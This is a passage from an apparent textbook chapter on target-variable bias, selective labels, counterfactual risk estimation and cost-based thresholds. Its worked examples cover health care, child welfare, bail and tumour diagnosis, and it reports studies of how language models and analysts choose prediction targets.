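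A better model can't help, because this one already predicts cost perfectly. Telling an imperfect model which group each patient belongs to wouldn't help either, because it would only learn more exactly that group B costs less. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) describes the general problem, calling a proxy biased if people from different groups who share a score still differ in the true outcome, even when the model predicts the proxy as well as possible for each group. Fitting a separate model for each group can itself introduce unfairness when the proxy is biased in this way.

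A second measure can expose the problem if group membership affects it only through true need. Mhasawade and colleagues show that if patients with equal scores differ by group on such a measure, they must also differ in need. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that need is equal, because a noisy measure can miss a real difference. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider this kind of bias harder to detect than others. The example suggests that this is because the usual tests compare predictions with the faulty label itself.

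### Comparing labels on the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way, each on a different label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table shows the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores, among people whose records the researchers kept out of training.

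| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last. A developer who looked only at predictive performance might still think the choice of label unimportant, because each model did best on its own label and fairly well on the others. The results don't prove that chronic conditions are the right label. Care management works mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, so a programme could reasonably choose avoidable cost. Total cost would be harder to defend because it includes planned surgery and specialist appointments, where Black patients' spending was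 lower.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random choice among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and selection by predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) introduces a measure called AEquity and applies it to the same three labels. The paper uses a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, with equal numbers from each race, and concludes that a sample this small is enough to identify the least distorted label.

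If cost is the only label available, developers can still limit the damage through their choice of features. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, 2024) trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer's team had released. One model used 150 features, including past costs and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions, and it selected more Black patients.

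More information made the predictions worse because past spending partly reflects access to care. Of two patients with the same diagnoses, the one with lower past costs will probably cost less next year too, but may be just as ill. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show when to leave out an extra feature that has a linear effect in the model. Leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome if, among otherwise similar people, the feature is positively correlated with the label but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or vice versa. Checking this requires either assuming something about the true outcome or measuring it, and they recommend measuring it for a subset of people where possible.

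Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked beyond race in a later analysis of the synthetic data, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, although hospitals did not use it that way. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions and the average outcome was 1.36. But predictions were 0.78 conditions too low for the third of records from patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too high everywhere else. Among the sickest 3%, the average prediction was 4.3 conditions and the actual average was 7.7.

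The group with low predictions contained 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients'. Part of the racial gap therefore comes from a failure that affects very sick patients of both races, although a racial gap also remained within the group. When Modenesi and colleagues trained a model to predict chronic conditions instead, they found no detectable error in any of the groups, so very sick White patients would benefit from the change of label too.

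### The manufacturer's test and what followed

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the features and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

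In the example of groups A and B, suppose the programme averages cost with an unbiased measure of need. The index for a patient in group B is then 0.85 times need, so they qualify at a need of 11.8 instead of 14.3. Combining labels reduces a bias that only one of them has, but it doesn't help if both are biased in the same way, as cost and recorded diagnoses might be for people who rarely see a doctor. The weights also involve a judgement about how much saving money matters compared with treating illness, so the managers should set them openly.

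Optum confirmed the results but called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It said the cost model was only one of many things meant to guide selection, the most important being the doctor's expertise. The enrolment figures give little support to this defence, at least at the hospital in the study. According to the civil liberties group NYCLU, New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation into the product, Impact Pro.

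Obermeyer and colleagues hoped the manufacturer would include the improvements in a future version. The 84% figure comes from a test on past data, so it does not show that hospitals later enrolled different patients. Another vendor, Milliman (2020), applied a similar definition of bias to two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, and reported no sign of racial bias.

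### Five sources of target variable bias

Cost differs from need because of how people come to receive care. Labels can go wrong in other ways too. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "target variable bias" for any systematic difference between the outcome that decision-makers care about and the label that stands in for it.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
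|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label is a distorted measure of the construct | Spending understates the needs of people with poor access to care |
| Intervention effects | An earlier decision changed the outcome | Nurse visits kept a high-risk patient out of hospital |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after certain decisions | A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid |
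| Selection bias | Earlier decisions left some kinds of people over- or under-represented in the records | Judges rarely released one group, so few of its outcomes are on record |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | A doctor enrolled a patient who seemed confused, but did not record the confusion |

Measurement error can affect any label. The other rows of the table apply only where earlier decisions influenced the outcomes or determined which ones were observed. Those cases require statistical corrections as well as a careful choice of label.

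Guerdan and colleagues divide building a classifier into two steps, measurement and prediction. Measurement turns the construct into a label, which the classifier then learns to predict. Ordinary accuracy tests check only the prediction step.

The researchers also suggest several ways to check the measurement. Developers can train a model on one proxy and test it on others that experts also consider relevant, as Obermeyer's team did with cost and illness. They can also check discriminant validity, which is whether the model predicts the intended outcome better than outcomes it should not predict. If a score for medical need tracks distance to the nearest clinic more closely than it tracks blood test results, it probably measures access to care.

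A sensitivity analysis estimates how large the measurement error would have to be to change a conclusion. If group B received 95% of group A's spending instead of 70%, it would qualify at a need of 10.5 instead of 14.3. The managers might tolerate that, since group A qualifies at 10. In the Oracle Test, proposed by Alexandra Chouldechova and her co-authors, developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry them. For groups A and B, the remaining worry is the difference between 10 and 14.3.

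### How data scientists choose in practice

Textbooks on measurement advise defining a construct before collecting data to measure it, but data scientists often have to work in the other direction. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Most started from the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed usable. They wanted it to be valid, easy to predict, simple to explain, cheap to maintain and available at other institutions.

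The interviews identified five ways of arriving at a target:

- **Piggybacking** reuses a target from earlier work. One participant proposed predicting whether applicants would reach a college grade average of 3.0 because other admissions teams had done so.
- **Composing** combines several outcomes. Another participant measured "work ethic" by how far students' grades exceeded or fell short of what their test scores predicted.
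- **Swapping** replaces an outcome that turns out to be unsuitable, for example because it is hard to predict.
- **Bridging** uses a cheap outcome after checking it against a better one that is available for only a few people.
- **Refining** adjusts a definition. A participant who worked on animal diseases went through 20 to 30 rounds of changes with a vet, and accepted that about 10% of cases might still have the wrong label.

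Participants were often flexible about validity but strict about predictive performance. One used an AUC of 0.7 as the cut-off for continuing a project. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. No single number measures validity, so a strict cut-off for predictive performance can favour a label that is easy to predict over one that is closer to the construct.

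In a project on the complications of diabetes, a researcher first tried to predict heart problems, found this difficult, and switched to kidney function. The model's inputs included kidney markers closely related to the new outcome, so it was unclear whether the model had learned anything useful. The researcher accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.

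Another participant's team had built an accurate model to predict the results of tests for coeliac disease, and planned to use it on everyone who came to a general clinic. The participant asked who gets recorded and noticed that doctors had ordered the tests only for people who already looked ill, so the records contained almost nothing about other patients. The model's good performance had hidden this problem, and a higher AUC would not have fixed it. The team found no way around it and abandoned the project.

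The fifteen participants came from the researchers' professional networks, so the interviews show how such choices can happen rather than how common each one is.

### Labels that nobody can know

Sometimes the missing labels are impossible to obtain. After a cardiac arrest, many patients are in a coma, and doctors have to judge whether a patient could ever wake up. If they see no chance, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support, and the patient dies, so nobody can find out whether that patient would have recovered.

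*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) studied 2,676 such patients from one American medical centre. The researchers knew the true outcome for only 1,026, because doctors had withdrawn life support from the other 1,650. The paper uses the term "label indeterminacy" for cases like this, where some labels are unknowable and there is no principled way to choose among the methods of filling them in.

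The ten models differed in how their training handled patients with unknown labels. Some left these patients out. One was trained as if every withdrawal had been correct, with no recovery as the label. Another used the outcome of the most similar patient whose outcome was known. For most of the withdrawn cases, three experts from an international panel of 38 had estimated the patient's chance of recovery. Several models used the average of these estimates, the most optimistic one, or only the cases where the experts agreed.

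The ten models performed almost equally well on patients with known outcomes, with AUCs between 0.921 and 0.927, but their predictions differed widely for patients with unknown outcomes. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for continuing life support. At that threshold, the model built on the assumption that past withdrawals were correct would have recommended withdrawal for 52.0% of the patients with unknown outcomes, compared with 0.6% for the model based on the most optimistic expert.

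For 323 patients, or 19.6%, at least one model gave a chance of recovery of 1% or less while another gave more than 10%. Rescaling the predictions would not resolve these conflicts, because the models also ranked patients differently. For 74 patients, at least one model's ranking put them in the bottom third for recovery while another's put them in the top third.

Developers cannot determine which of these models to use by testing them on the known cases. Schoeffer and colleagues advise developers to compare predictions on the unknown cases as well, and to report how they filled in the labels and which assumptions they could not verify. They also suggest predicting something knowable, such as how experts assessed similar patients or whether those experts agreed. A doctor would then know that the number describes expert opinion, though it would not tell them whether a patient will wake up.

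### When an imperfect label is good enough

Every label in the health programme's table misses someone, so the managers have to decide which errors they can accept. An error that affects everyone equally may do no harm. If groups A and B both received 70% of the usual spending, ranking patients by cost would still put them in order of need. Random errors are also less serious than systematic ones. They waste some places, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when the label differs from the truth only by independent noise, adding information generally improves predictions of the truth. The managers should worry about errors that vary with a patient's characteristics and change who gets a place.

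The choice of label also depends on the stakes of the decision. One of the fifteen data scientists worked on an online mathematics platform and wanted to know whether new wording helped weak readers. Few schools could supply reading scores, so the team predicted reading ability from pupils' work in an early lesson and checked the predictions against the scores it had. The participant considered this good enough for judging lesson content, but would have wanted stronger evidence for a decision such as university admission.

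The health programme's managers could have nurses assess 50 patients from each group whose scores are close to the cut-off. If the assessments of patients with similar scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between the two group averages would have a standard error of 0.8 points. A gap of 4.3, as in the example, would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the managers would need another label. A gap of 1 could easily be due to chance, so they would have to assess more patients before deciding whether it was real and whether they could accept it.

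## Correcting for labels shaped by earlier decisions

Suppose the nurses find no gap between the groups, and the managers choose emergency admission as their label. The managers want to know who would end up in hospital without a visit, but the records could still mislead them. Nurse visits in earlier years kept some patients out of hospital, so a classifier trained on those records will rate similar patients as low-risk.

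Earlier decisions can affect the recorded outcomes, which researchers call decision dependency. In the related problem of selective labels, an earlier decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome at all. For example, a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long studied the same problem under the name "verification bias". If doctors give a definitive test only to selected patients, estimates of how well a cheaper test works can be wrong.

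*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for two versions of the problem. In one, the outcome exists but nobody has seen it, like coeliac disease in a patient who was never tested. A clinic can fill in these missing labels by testing more people. In the other, the outcome never occurs, like repayment of a loan that the bank refused. The bank can find out whether such applicants would repay only by lending to them.

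### The outcome if nobody acts

When someone phones a child-welfare hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation. Coston and colleagues describe this decision as a judgement about how likely the child is to be harmed if the agency does nothing more.

Nobody records harm directly, so a classifier needs a proxy. The Family Screening Tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scored children by their risk of removal from home. Its developers defended this choice by showing that high-scoring children were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries later. But removal usually follows an investigation, so children whose cases workers closed without one were unlikely to receive that label. A classifier could instead predict whether the hotline will get a new report about the child within six months, which can happen to any child.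 But this label is subject to decision dependency, because an investigation can bring counselling and home visits that prevent the next report.

T is 1 if the agency investigated a family and 0 if it did not, Y is 1 if a new report followed and 0 if not, and X is the family's recorded features. Each family has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with an investigation and Y(0) without one, and the records contain only the one that happened. The call worker needs E[Y(0) | X], the chance of a new report without an investigation for families with features X. A classifier trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X], the chance of a new report under the agency's past mix of decisions.

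Suppose the hotline has records of 1,000 isolated parents and 1,000 families in custody disputes. Isolated parents have a 40% risk of a new report if the agency does nothing and 10% if it investigates, because the services help them. Families in custody disputes have a 20% risk either way.

| | Isolated parents | Custody disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Families investigated | 900 | 200 |
| New reports among them | 90 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
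| Families not investigated | 100 | 800 |
| New reports among them | 40 (40%) | 160 (20%) |
| New reports among all 1,000 | 130 (13%) | 200 (20%) |

A classifier trained on the bottom row wrongly ranks custody disputes above isolated parents. If the agency can investigate 1,000 families and uses this ranking, it will investigate every custody dispute and no isolated parents, and 600 new reports will follow, compared with 300 under the opposite ranking. Yet the classifier's scores of 13% and 20% are perfectly calibrated against the records.

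For each type of family, the recorded rate equals the risk without action minus the share investigated times the reduction in risk. For isolated parents, that is 40% − 0.9 × 30% = 13%. The classifier therefore makes its largest errors on the families the agency previously helped most often and most effectively.

In the real Allegheny data, workers opened investigations in about half of cases, and 25% of children had a new report. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, estimate that this share would have been 30% if the agency had investigated nobody and 20% if it had investigated everyone. The five-point gap between 25% and 30% is an average, so it doesn't show how much the ranking of families would change.

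### Two ways to recover the missing quantity

The simpler correction is to train only on families that the agency did not investigate. It rests on two steps:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first step assumes that, among families with the same recorded features, the workers' choices were unrelated to what would have happened without an investigation. Statisticians call this assumption conditional ignorability. The second step holds because an uninvestigated family's recorded outcome is its outcome without an investigation. In the example, the correction gives 40 ÷ 100 = 40% for isolated parents and 160 ÷ 800 = 20% for custody disputes, which ranks the two groups correctly.

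The other correction also learns only from the outcomes of uninvestigated families, but gives each of them a weight. Let p₀(X) be the share of families with features X that the agency did not investigate. Each uninvestigated family gets the weight w = 1/p₀(X), and each investigated family gets a weight of zero. Then

E[wY | X] = p₀(X) × (1/p₀(X)) × E[Y | X, T = 0] = E[Y(0) | X]

The 100 uninvestigated isolated parents each count ten times, so their 40 new reports stand for 400 among 1,000 families. The 800 uninvestigated custody disputes each count 1.25 times, so their 160 new reports stand for 200 among 1,000. The rates are again 40% for isolated parents and 20% for custody disputes.

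The two methods agree exactly here because the model can give each type of family its own score. With hundreds of features, a model can't fit every type of family exactly. Eight-ninths of the uninvestigated families are in custody disputes, so an unweighted model will fit those families best. Weighting makes the training sample resemble everyone who might come to the hotline, but it makes the estimates noisier when a few families have very large weights.

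Both methods estimate risk without action. To estimate the benefit of acting, the agency can repeat the calculation for investigated families and subtract. The difference is 30 points for isolated parents and zero for custody disputes, so investigating custody disputes has no benefit by this measure. Tal points out that doctors choosing among several treatments may need a separate prediction for each one.

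### When the corrections fail

Ignorability fails if something missing from the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose half of the isolated parents have a 60% risk without an investigation, the other half have a 20% risk, and workers can hear the difference in the caller's voice. The workers investigate all the higher-risk cases and 80% of the lower-risk ones. The 100 uninvestigated families are therefore all lower-risk, with 20 new reports among them. Both corrections put the risk for isolated parents at 20%, although the true average is 40%, so these parents now appear no more at risk than families in custody disputes.

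Nothing in the data would expose this error. The agency would have to ask workers what they listen for, and start recording it.

The corrections also need some uninvestigated families of every kind, a condition known as overlap or positivity. With 100 isolated parents, the 40% estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and with 10 parents the margin would be about 30 points. With none, the software would still produce a score, but only by extrapolating from other kinds of families.

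Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) argue in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* that assuming overlap is often reasonable, because organisations want a model's help with cases that people could decide either way. That argument applies to records from before a classifier is deployed. But once an organisation applies a fixed threshold, its model determines which outcomes the organisation sees next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this situation.

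If the hotline followed the correct ranking and investigated all 1,000 isolated parents, it would have no uninvestigated ones to learn from the next year. If it instead retrained on each year's full records, the rate for isolated parents would be 10% after a year of investigations, and they would fall to the bottom of the list. The agency would then stop investigating them, their rate would rise to 40%, and they would return to the top. New reports would alternate between 300 and 600 a year.

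### Judges, bail and the defendants nobody released

The best-known study of selective labels concerns bail. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, largely by predicting what the defendant would do if released. If the judge jails the defendant, nobody can see whether that prediction was right.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that New York City courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges are much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. An algorithm picks 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers compare offences among the remaining 80 with offences among the strict judge's 80. The algorithm only picks people whose behaviour after release is on record,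 so the comparison needs no guesses about missing outcomes.

The study's headline figures come from a broader simulation in which the algorithm could also release people whom judges had jailed. The results suggested that ranking defendants by predicted risk could cut crime by up to 24.8% with no more people in jail, or cut the jail population by 42% with no more crime. "Crime" in the New York data meant failing to appear in court. The researchers found similar results in national data and concluded that judges tend to treat noise as signal.

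The simulation used the first correction above for the jailed defendants, inferring their outcomes from released defendants with similar records. It therefore has the same problem as with the caller's voice, because a judge sees the defendant in court and the algorithm does not. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as a basic limit. If judges act on unrecorded information, the data can generally only narrow the comparison between judge and algorithm to a range, and a single answer requires assumptions like ignorability and overlap.

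Evidence on judges' private information is mixed. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and most did no better than chance, which supports the bail study's view of the typical judge. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm, so some judges know something useful that the records lack.

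Another objection is that bail changes behaviour. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that arguments over cash bail are often about this effect. Critics say bail punishes the poor, while defenders say it deters people from offending. If bail does change behaviour, "the outcome if released" is not a single quantity, because a defendant released on $5,000 bail may behave differently from the same defendant released on a promise to return. A model trained on all released defendants mixes these outcomes, so it has a decision dependency problem as well as selective labels.

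### Leaving some decisions to chance

New York's lenient judges supplied missing labels by accident, but an organisation can collect them deliberately by deciding a small share of cases at random, as the tax agency does with its random audits. The chance of each decision is then known and doesn't depend on a caller's voice or a defendant's manner, so ignorability holds by design. Overlap also holds for every kind of case that the organisation includes in the random share.

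Deciding cases at random puts some of the people involved at greater risk. If the hotline leaves 100 isolated parents without an investigation, it should expect 30 more new reports than if it had investigated them all, and the resulting estimate will have a 10-point margin of error. Halving that margin would require leaving 400 such parents without an investigation, with 120 extra new reports expected.

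The cost of gathering this information is easier to calculate for a lender. With the earlier figures of $300 earned on a repaid loan and $2,000 lost on a default, lending to 200 applicants with a 30% chance of default would cost the lender an expected $78,000. Borrowers would bear part of the cost too, since about 60 of them would default and lose $1,500 each.

Randomising only near the threshold loses less expected value than randomising across all cases, because either decision has about the same expected value there. But the results provide little evidence about cases far from the threshold, and a lender that has always refused a whole class of applicants may need to know about those cases. Some decisions should never be randomised. An agency should not decide at random whether to investigate when a child has serious unexplained injuries, though it doesn't need a classifier to make that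 decision either.

Comatose patients are a harder case, because doctors are unsure about many of them and cannot withdraw life support at random. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores models against actual outcomes for patients whose outcomes are known, and against experts' estimates for the rest. The second score measures agreement with experts, who may share the beliefs that led to the withdrawals.

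### When the label is also a poor proxy

Decisions can change both the target and how accurately a label measures it. Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed the care-management data in which cost was the proxy for medical need. Among patients outside the programme, cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% of those without high need and missed 39% of those with it. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%. Closer supervision probably explains the difference, since patients who see a nurse regularly incur costs even when they are fairly well.

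A correction that assumes one pair of error rates for all patients will therefore be wrong for enrolled patients. Training only on unenrolled patients deals with the effect of the programme, but the model still predicts cost instead of need. Guerdan and colleagues developed a method that handles both problems by reweighting the cases and adjusting the loss for the label's error rates. In their experiments, models were considerably less reliable when only one of the problems was corrected. The method requires the error rates, or assumptions strong enough to estimate them, and these have to come from people who know how the records were produced.

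### Do language models pick the right target?

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write their prediction code, and a short request can leave the choice of target to the model. To test what happens then, Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a task description, a data dictionary and ten sample rows, and asked for Python code. Six of the models predate September 2026, and the other five, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were the newest available that month.

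The study covered three settings: new reports to a child-welfare hotline, the cost of care for patients who might join a care-management programme, and the earnings of jobseekers who might join a training scheme. In each, the right target was the expected outcome without the intervention. The researchers accepted both corrections described above. They also accepted a model trained on everybody with the decision as a feature, provided the code set that feature to "no intervention" when making predictions.

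The study used seven prompts, ranging from no hint to full instructions. Each model answered each prompt 30 times per dataset, for a total of 9,240 responses, counting a second version of the child-welfare data. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the six older models in the study, graded all the responses, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. The two agreed on the newer models' choice of target in 104 of 105 cases in the main sample. The table shows the share of responses with the right target for four of the seven prompts, first for the six older models and then for the five newer ones.

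| What the prompt added | Child welfare | Employment | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0%, 23% | 20%, 78% | 0%, 2% |
| Plain account of how decisions may affect outcomes | 51%, 100% | 51%, 99% | 57%, 99% |
| Formal target and assumption | 93%, 100% | 99%, 100% | 96%, 100% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | 99%, 100% | 99%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

With no hint, the newer models differed greatly. In child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right target in 24 of 30 responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30, while the other three models chose it in 3 of 90 combined. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each got all 30 employment responses right. Zhang and Coston suspect this is because the employment data are well known in causal inference research, so the problem and its solution may have been in the models' training data.

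The plain account was a fairly strong hint. For child welfare, it included a sentence explaining that screening might have protective effects and that the model could use the screening decision during training. Analysts who can write that sentence have already noticed the problem, so the near-perfect scores in the second row are weak evidence about analysts who haven't.

Many responses named the problem but left it in the code. With no hint, the newer models did this in 57% of their child-welfare responses, 40% of their healthcare responses and 14% of their employment responses. Of the 86 such responses in child welfare, 63 warned explicitly that the code did not estimate risk without an investigation. In healthcare, only 25 of 60 did.

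The models' approach is partly defensible, since the prompt asked them to predict the recorded outcome. The size of the resulting error also varies. Only about 0.9% of the healthcare records belong to enrolled patients, so dropping them would change most predictions very little. In the child-welfare data, the agency had investigated about half of the families, so using the wrong target could easily reorder the list.

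Choosing the correct target also doesn't guarantee correct predictions. The researchers did not run the code, and the accepted procedures work only if ignorability and overlap hold. When simply told to train on untreated cases, nearly all the models did so, but only 2.4% of the older models' correct responses and 21.1% of the newer models' named any assumption behind this approach. The older models declined to rank individual children in 44 child-welfare responses, nearly all from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers left these out of the rates.

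Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, give some reason to doubt that an analyst would catch a wrong target. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to evaluate a programme with the help of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. According to Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, the programme was an advisory scheme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to choose an outcome measure (crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost), a comparison method, the farms to cover and their weights, and then recommend whether to expand or end the scheme.

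A coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each choice, and the analysts did not know this. They went with the agent on the four analytical choices 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Zhang and Coston report that the figure was 92% for the outcome measure. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

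Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The analysts might have resisted a clearly wrong suggestion, but predicting a recorded outcome doesn't look wrong, because most prediction code does it and the resulting model will pass an accuracy test.

Zhang and Coston advise analysts to state the target, the assumptions and the choice of training records in the request, and then to check the code rather than its accompanying explanation. They have not tested whether this advice helps. For the hotline, an analyst would first check how the code treats the 900 isolated parents whom the agency investigated.

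## Choosing the loss, the evaluation measure and the threshold

Suppose the analyst corrects the code, so that the hotline's classifier estimates the risk each family would face without an investigation. The agency still has to choose a loss for training, a measure for comparing the finished models, and a threshold for opening an investigation. Each choice contains an assumption about how bad each kind of mistake is, even if nobody made that assumption deliberately.

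### Why training uses a stand-in

The agency wants fewer wrong decisions, so the obvious loss is the number of mistakes. Suppose it investigates families with a score of at least 0.10, and the model gives 0.06 to a family that later has a new report. Raising that score to 0.07 would improve it, but the number of mistakes would stay the same. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) describes losses of this kind as flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. The gradient, the slope that the training program follows to reduce the loss, is therefore zero or undefined.

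Developers instead use a surrogate loss, a smooth function that falls whenever a score moves towards the label. The same small step lowers the squared loss from 0.884 to 0.865. Another common surrogate is log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily than squared loss does.

A surrogate loss rewards accuracy at every level of risk, but the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. If a family's true risk is 90% and the model puts it at 60%, the error adds 0.09 to the expected squared loss, and the agency investigates either way. If the true risk is 12% and the model puts it at 8%, the error adds only 0.0016, but the agency wrongly closes the case. *PolyStepOR* (2026) makes the same point about decisions in general. Training a model that cannot be accurate for everyone may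 reduce the larger error and leave the smaller one, even though only the smaller one changes the decision.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a case is positive, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, because it is a mistake only if the case is negative. Not acting has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Acting is at least as good when

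(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN, which rearranges to p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, far below the usual default of 0.5. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to Charles Elkan and adds that each case needs its own threshold if costs differ between cases, as they do when the hidden amount varies between tax returns.

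ADNEX is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors use it with a threshold of 10%, and patients above the threshold are candidates for more extensive surgery. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain that this means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds anywhere from 5% to 40% reasonable, so how much worse it is to miss a necessary operation than to perform an unnecessary one is a matter of judgement.

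Of 894 patients, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 0.10, the model flagged 414 of them and missed 20. It also flagged 164 patients with benign tumours. With a loss of 1 for each false positive and 9 for each missed malignancy, the total loss was 164 + (20 × 9) = 344. The total would have been 460 if everyone had received extensive surgery and 3,906 if no one had.

The formula assumes calibrated scores, but ADNEX's scores were not calibrated for these patients. There were 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX predicted, so a score of 0.10 meant a risk above 10%. The threshold with the lowest total cost was 0.06. Developers can rescale the scores to match the observed frequencies, or use a set of past cases to find the threshold with the lowest total cost.

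A good model can give poor results if its threshold is badly chosen. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) used 1,409 customers and assumed dollar costs to test a model that predicts which customers will leave a telephone company. The default threshold of 0.5 led to a total cost of $311,496. Another common choice, the threshold with the best F1 score, was 0.38 and led to a cost of $213,283. F1 combines recall (the share of positive cases that the model flags) with precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive). The cheapest threshold was 0.04, at $59,300, but it would mean contacting about 1,045 of the 1,409 customers, which a small team might not manage.

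### The less accurate model can be the better one

Suppose two models classify the same 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and a miss is again 9 times as bad as a false alarm.

| | Positives found | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 200 | 79% | 200 + 90 = 290 |
| Model B | 60 | 40 | 20 | 94% | 20 + 360 = 380 |
| Never act | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 900 |

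Model A serves the goal better, although its accuracy is 15 points lower than model B's and lower even than that of never acting. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, so model A's 180 extra false alarms outweigh the 30 extra positives it finds by six to one. The two models would be equally good if a miss were 6 times as bad as a false alarm, so the agency only needs to be confident that the ratio is above 6, not to know it exactly.

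### What each measure assumes

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) sorts evaluation measures by two features of the decision. One is whether the organisation can decide each case separately or has a fixed number of places to fill. The other is whether it knows the threshold, or the number of places, when it chooses the model.

| Measure | Assumption about the decision | Suitable use |
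|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Separate decisions, with misses and false alarms equally bad | Only when the costs really are equal |
| Top-k precision | The organisation acts on exactly k cases | A known number of places |
| AUC | Only the ranking matters, and the cut-off could fall anywhere in it | Comparing rankings when the number of places is unknown or varies |
| Net benefit | Separate decisions, with a known ratio of costs | An agreed threshold |
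| Brier score or log loss | Separate decisions, with an uncertain ratio of costs | A disputed threshold, or one that varies between users |

Top-k precision is the share of positives among the k highest-scoring cases. Model B flagged 80 cases, 60 of them positive, so its precision at k = 80 is 75%. Model A's precision over its 290 flagged cases is 31%, but a programme with 80 places should compare the models on their top 80 cases, and the table of errors doesn't show how many of Model A's top 80 are positive.

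Net benefit is the number of positives found minus t/(1 − t) times the number of false alarms, where t is the threshold. At t = 0.10, each false alarm counts as one-ninth of a positive. Per 1,000 cases, model A scores 90 − 200/9 = 67.8 and model B scores 60 − 20/9 = 57.8. Choosing model A over model B is therefore equivalent to finding 10 more positives with no additional false alarms.

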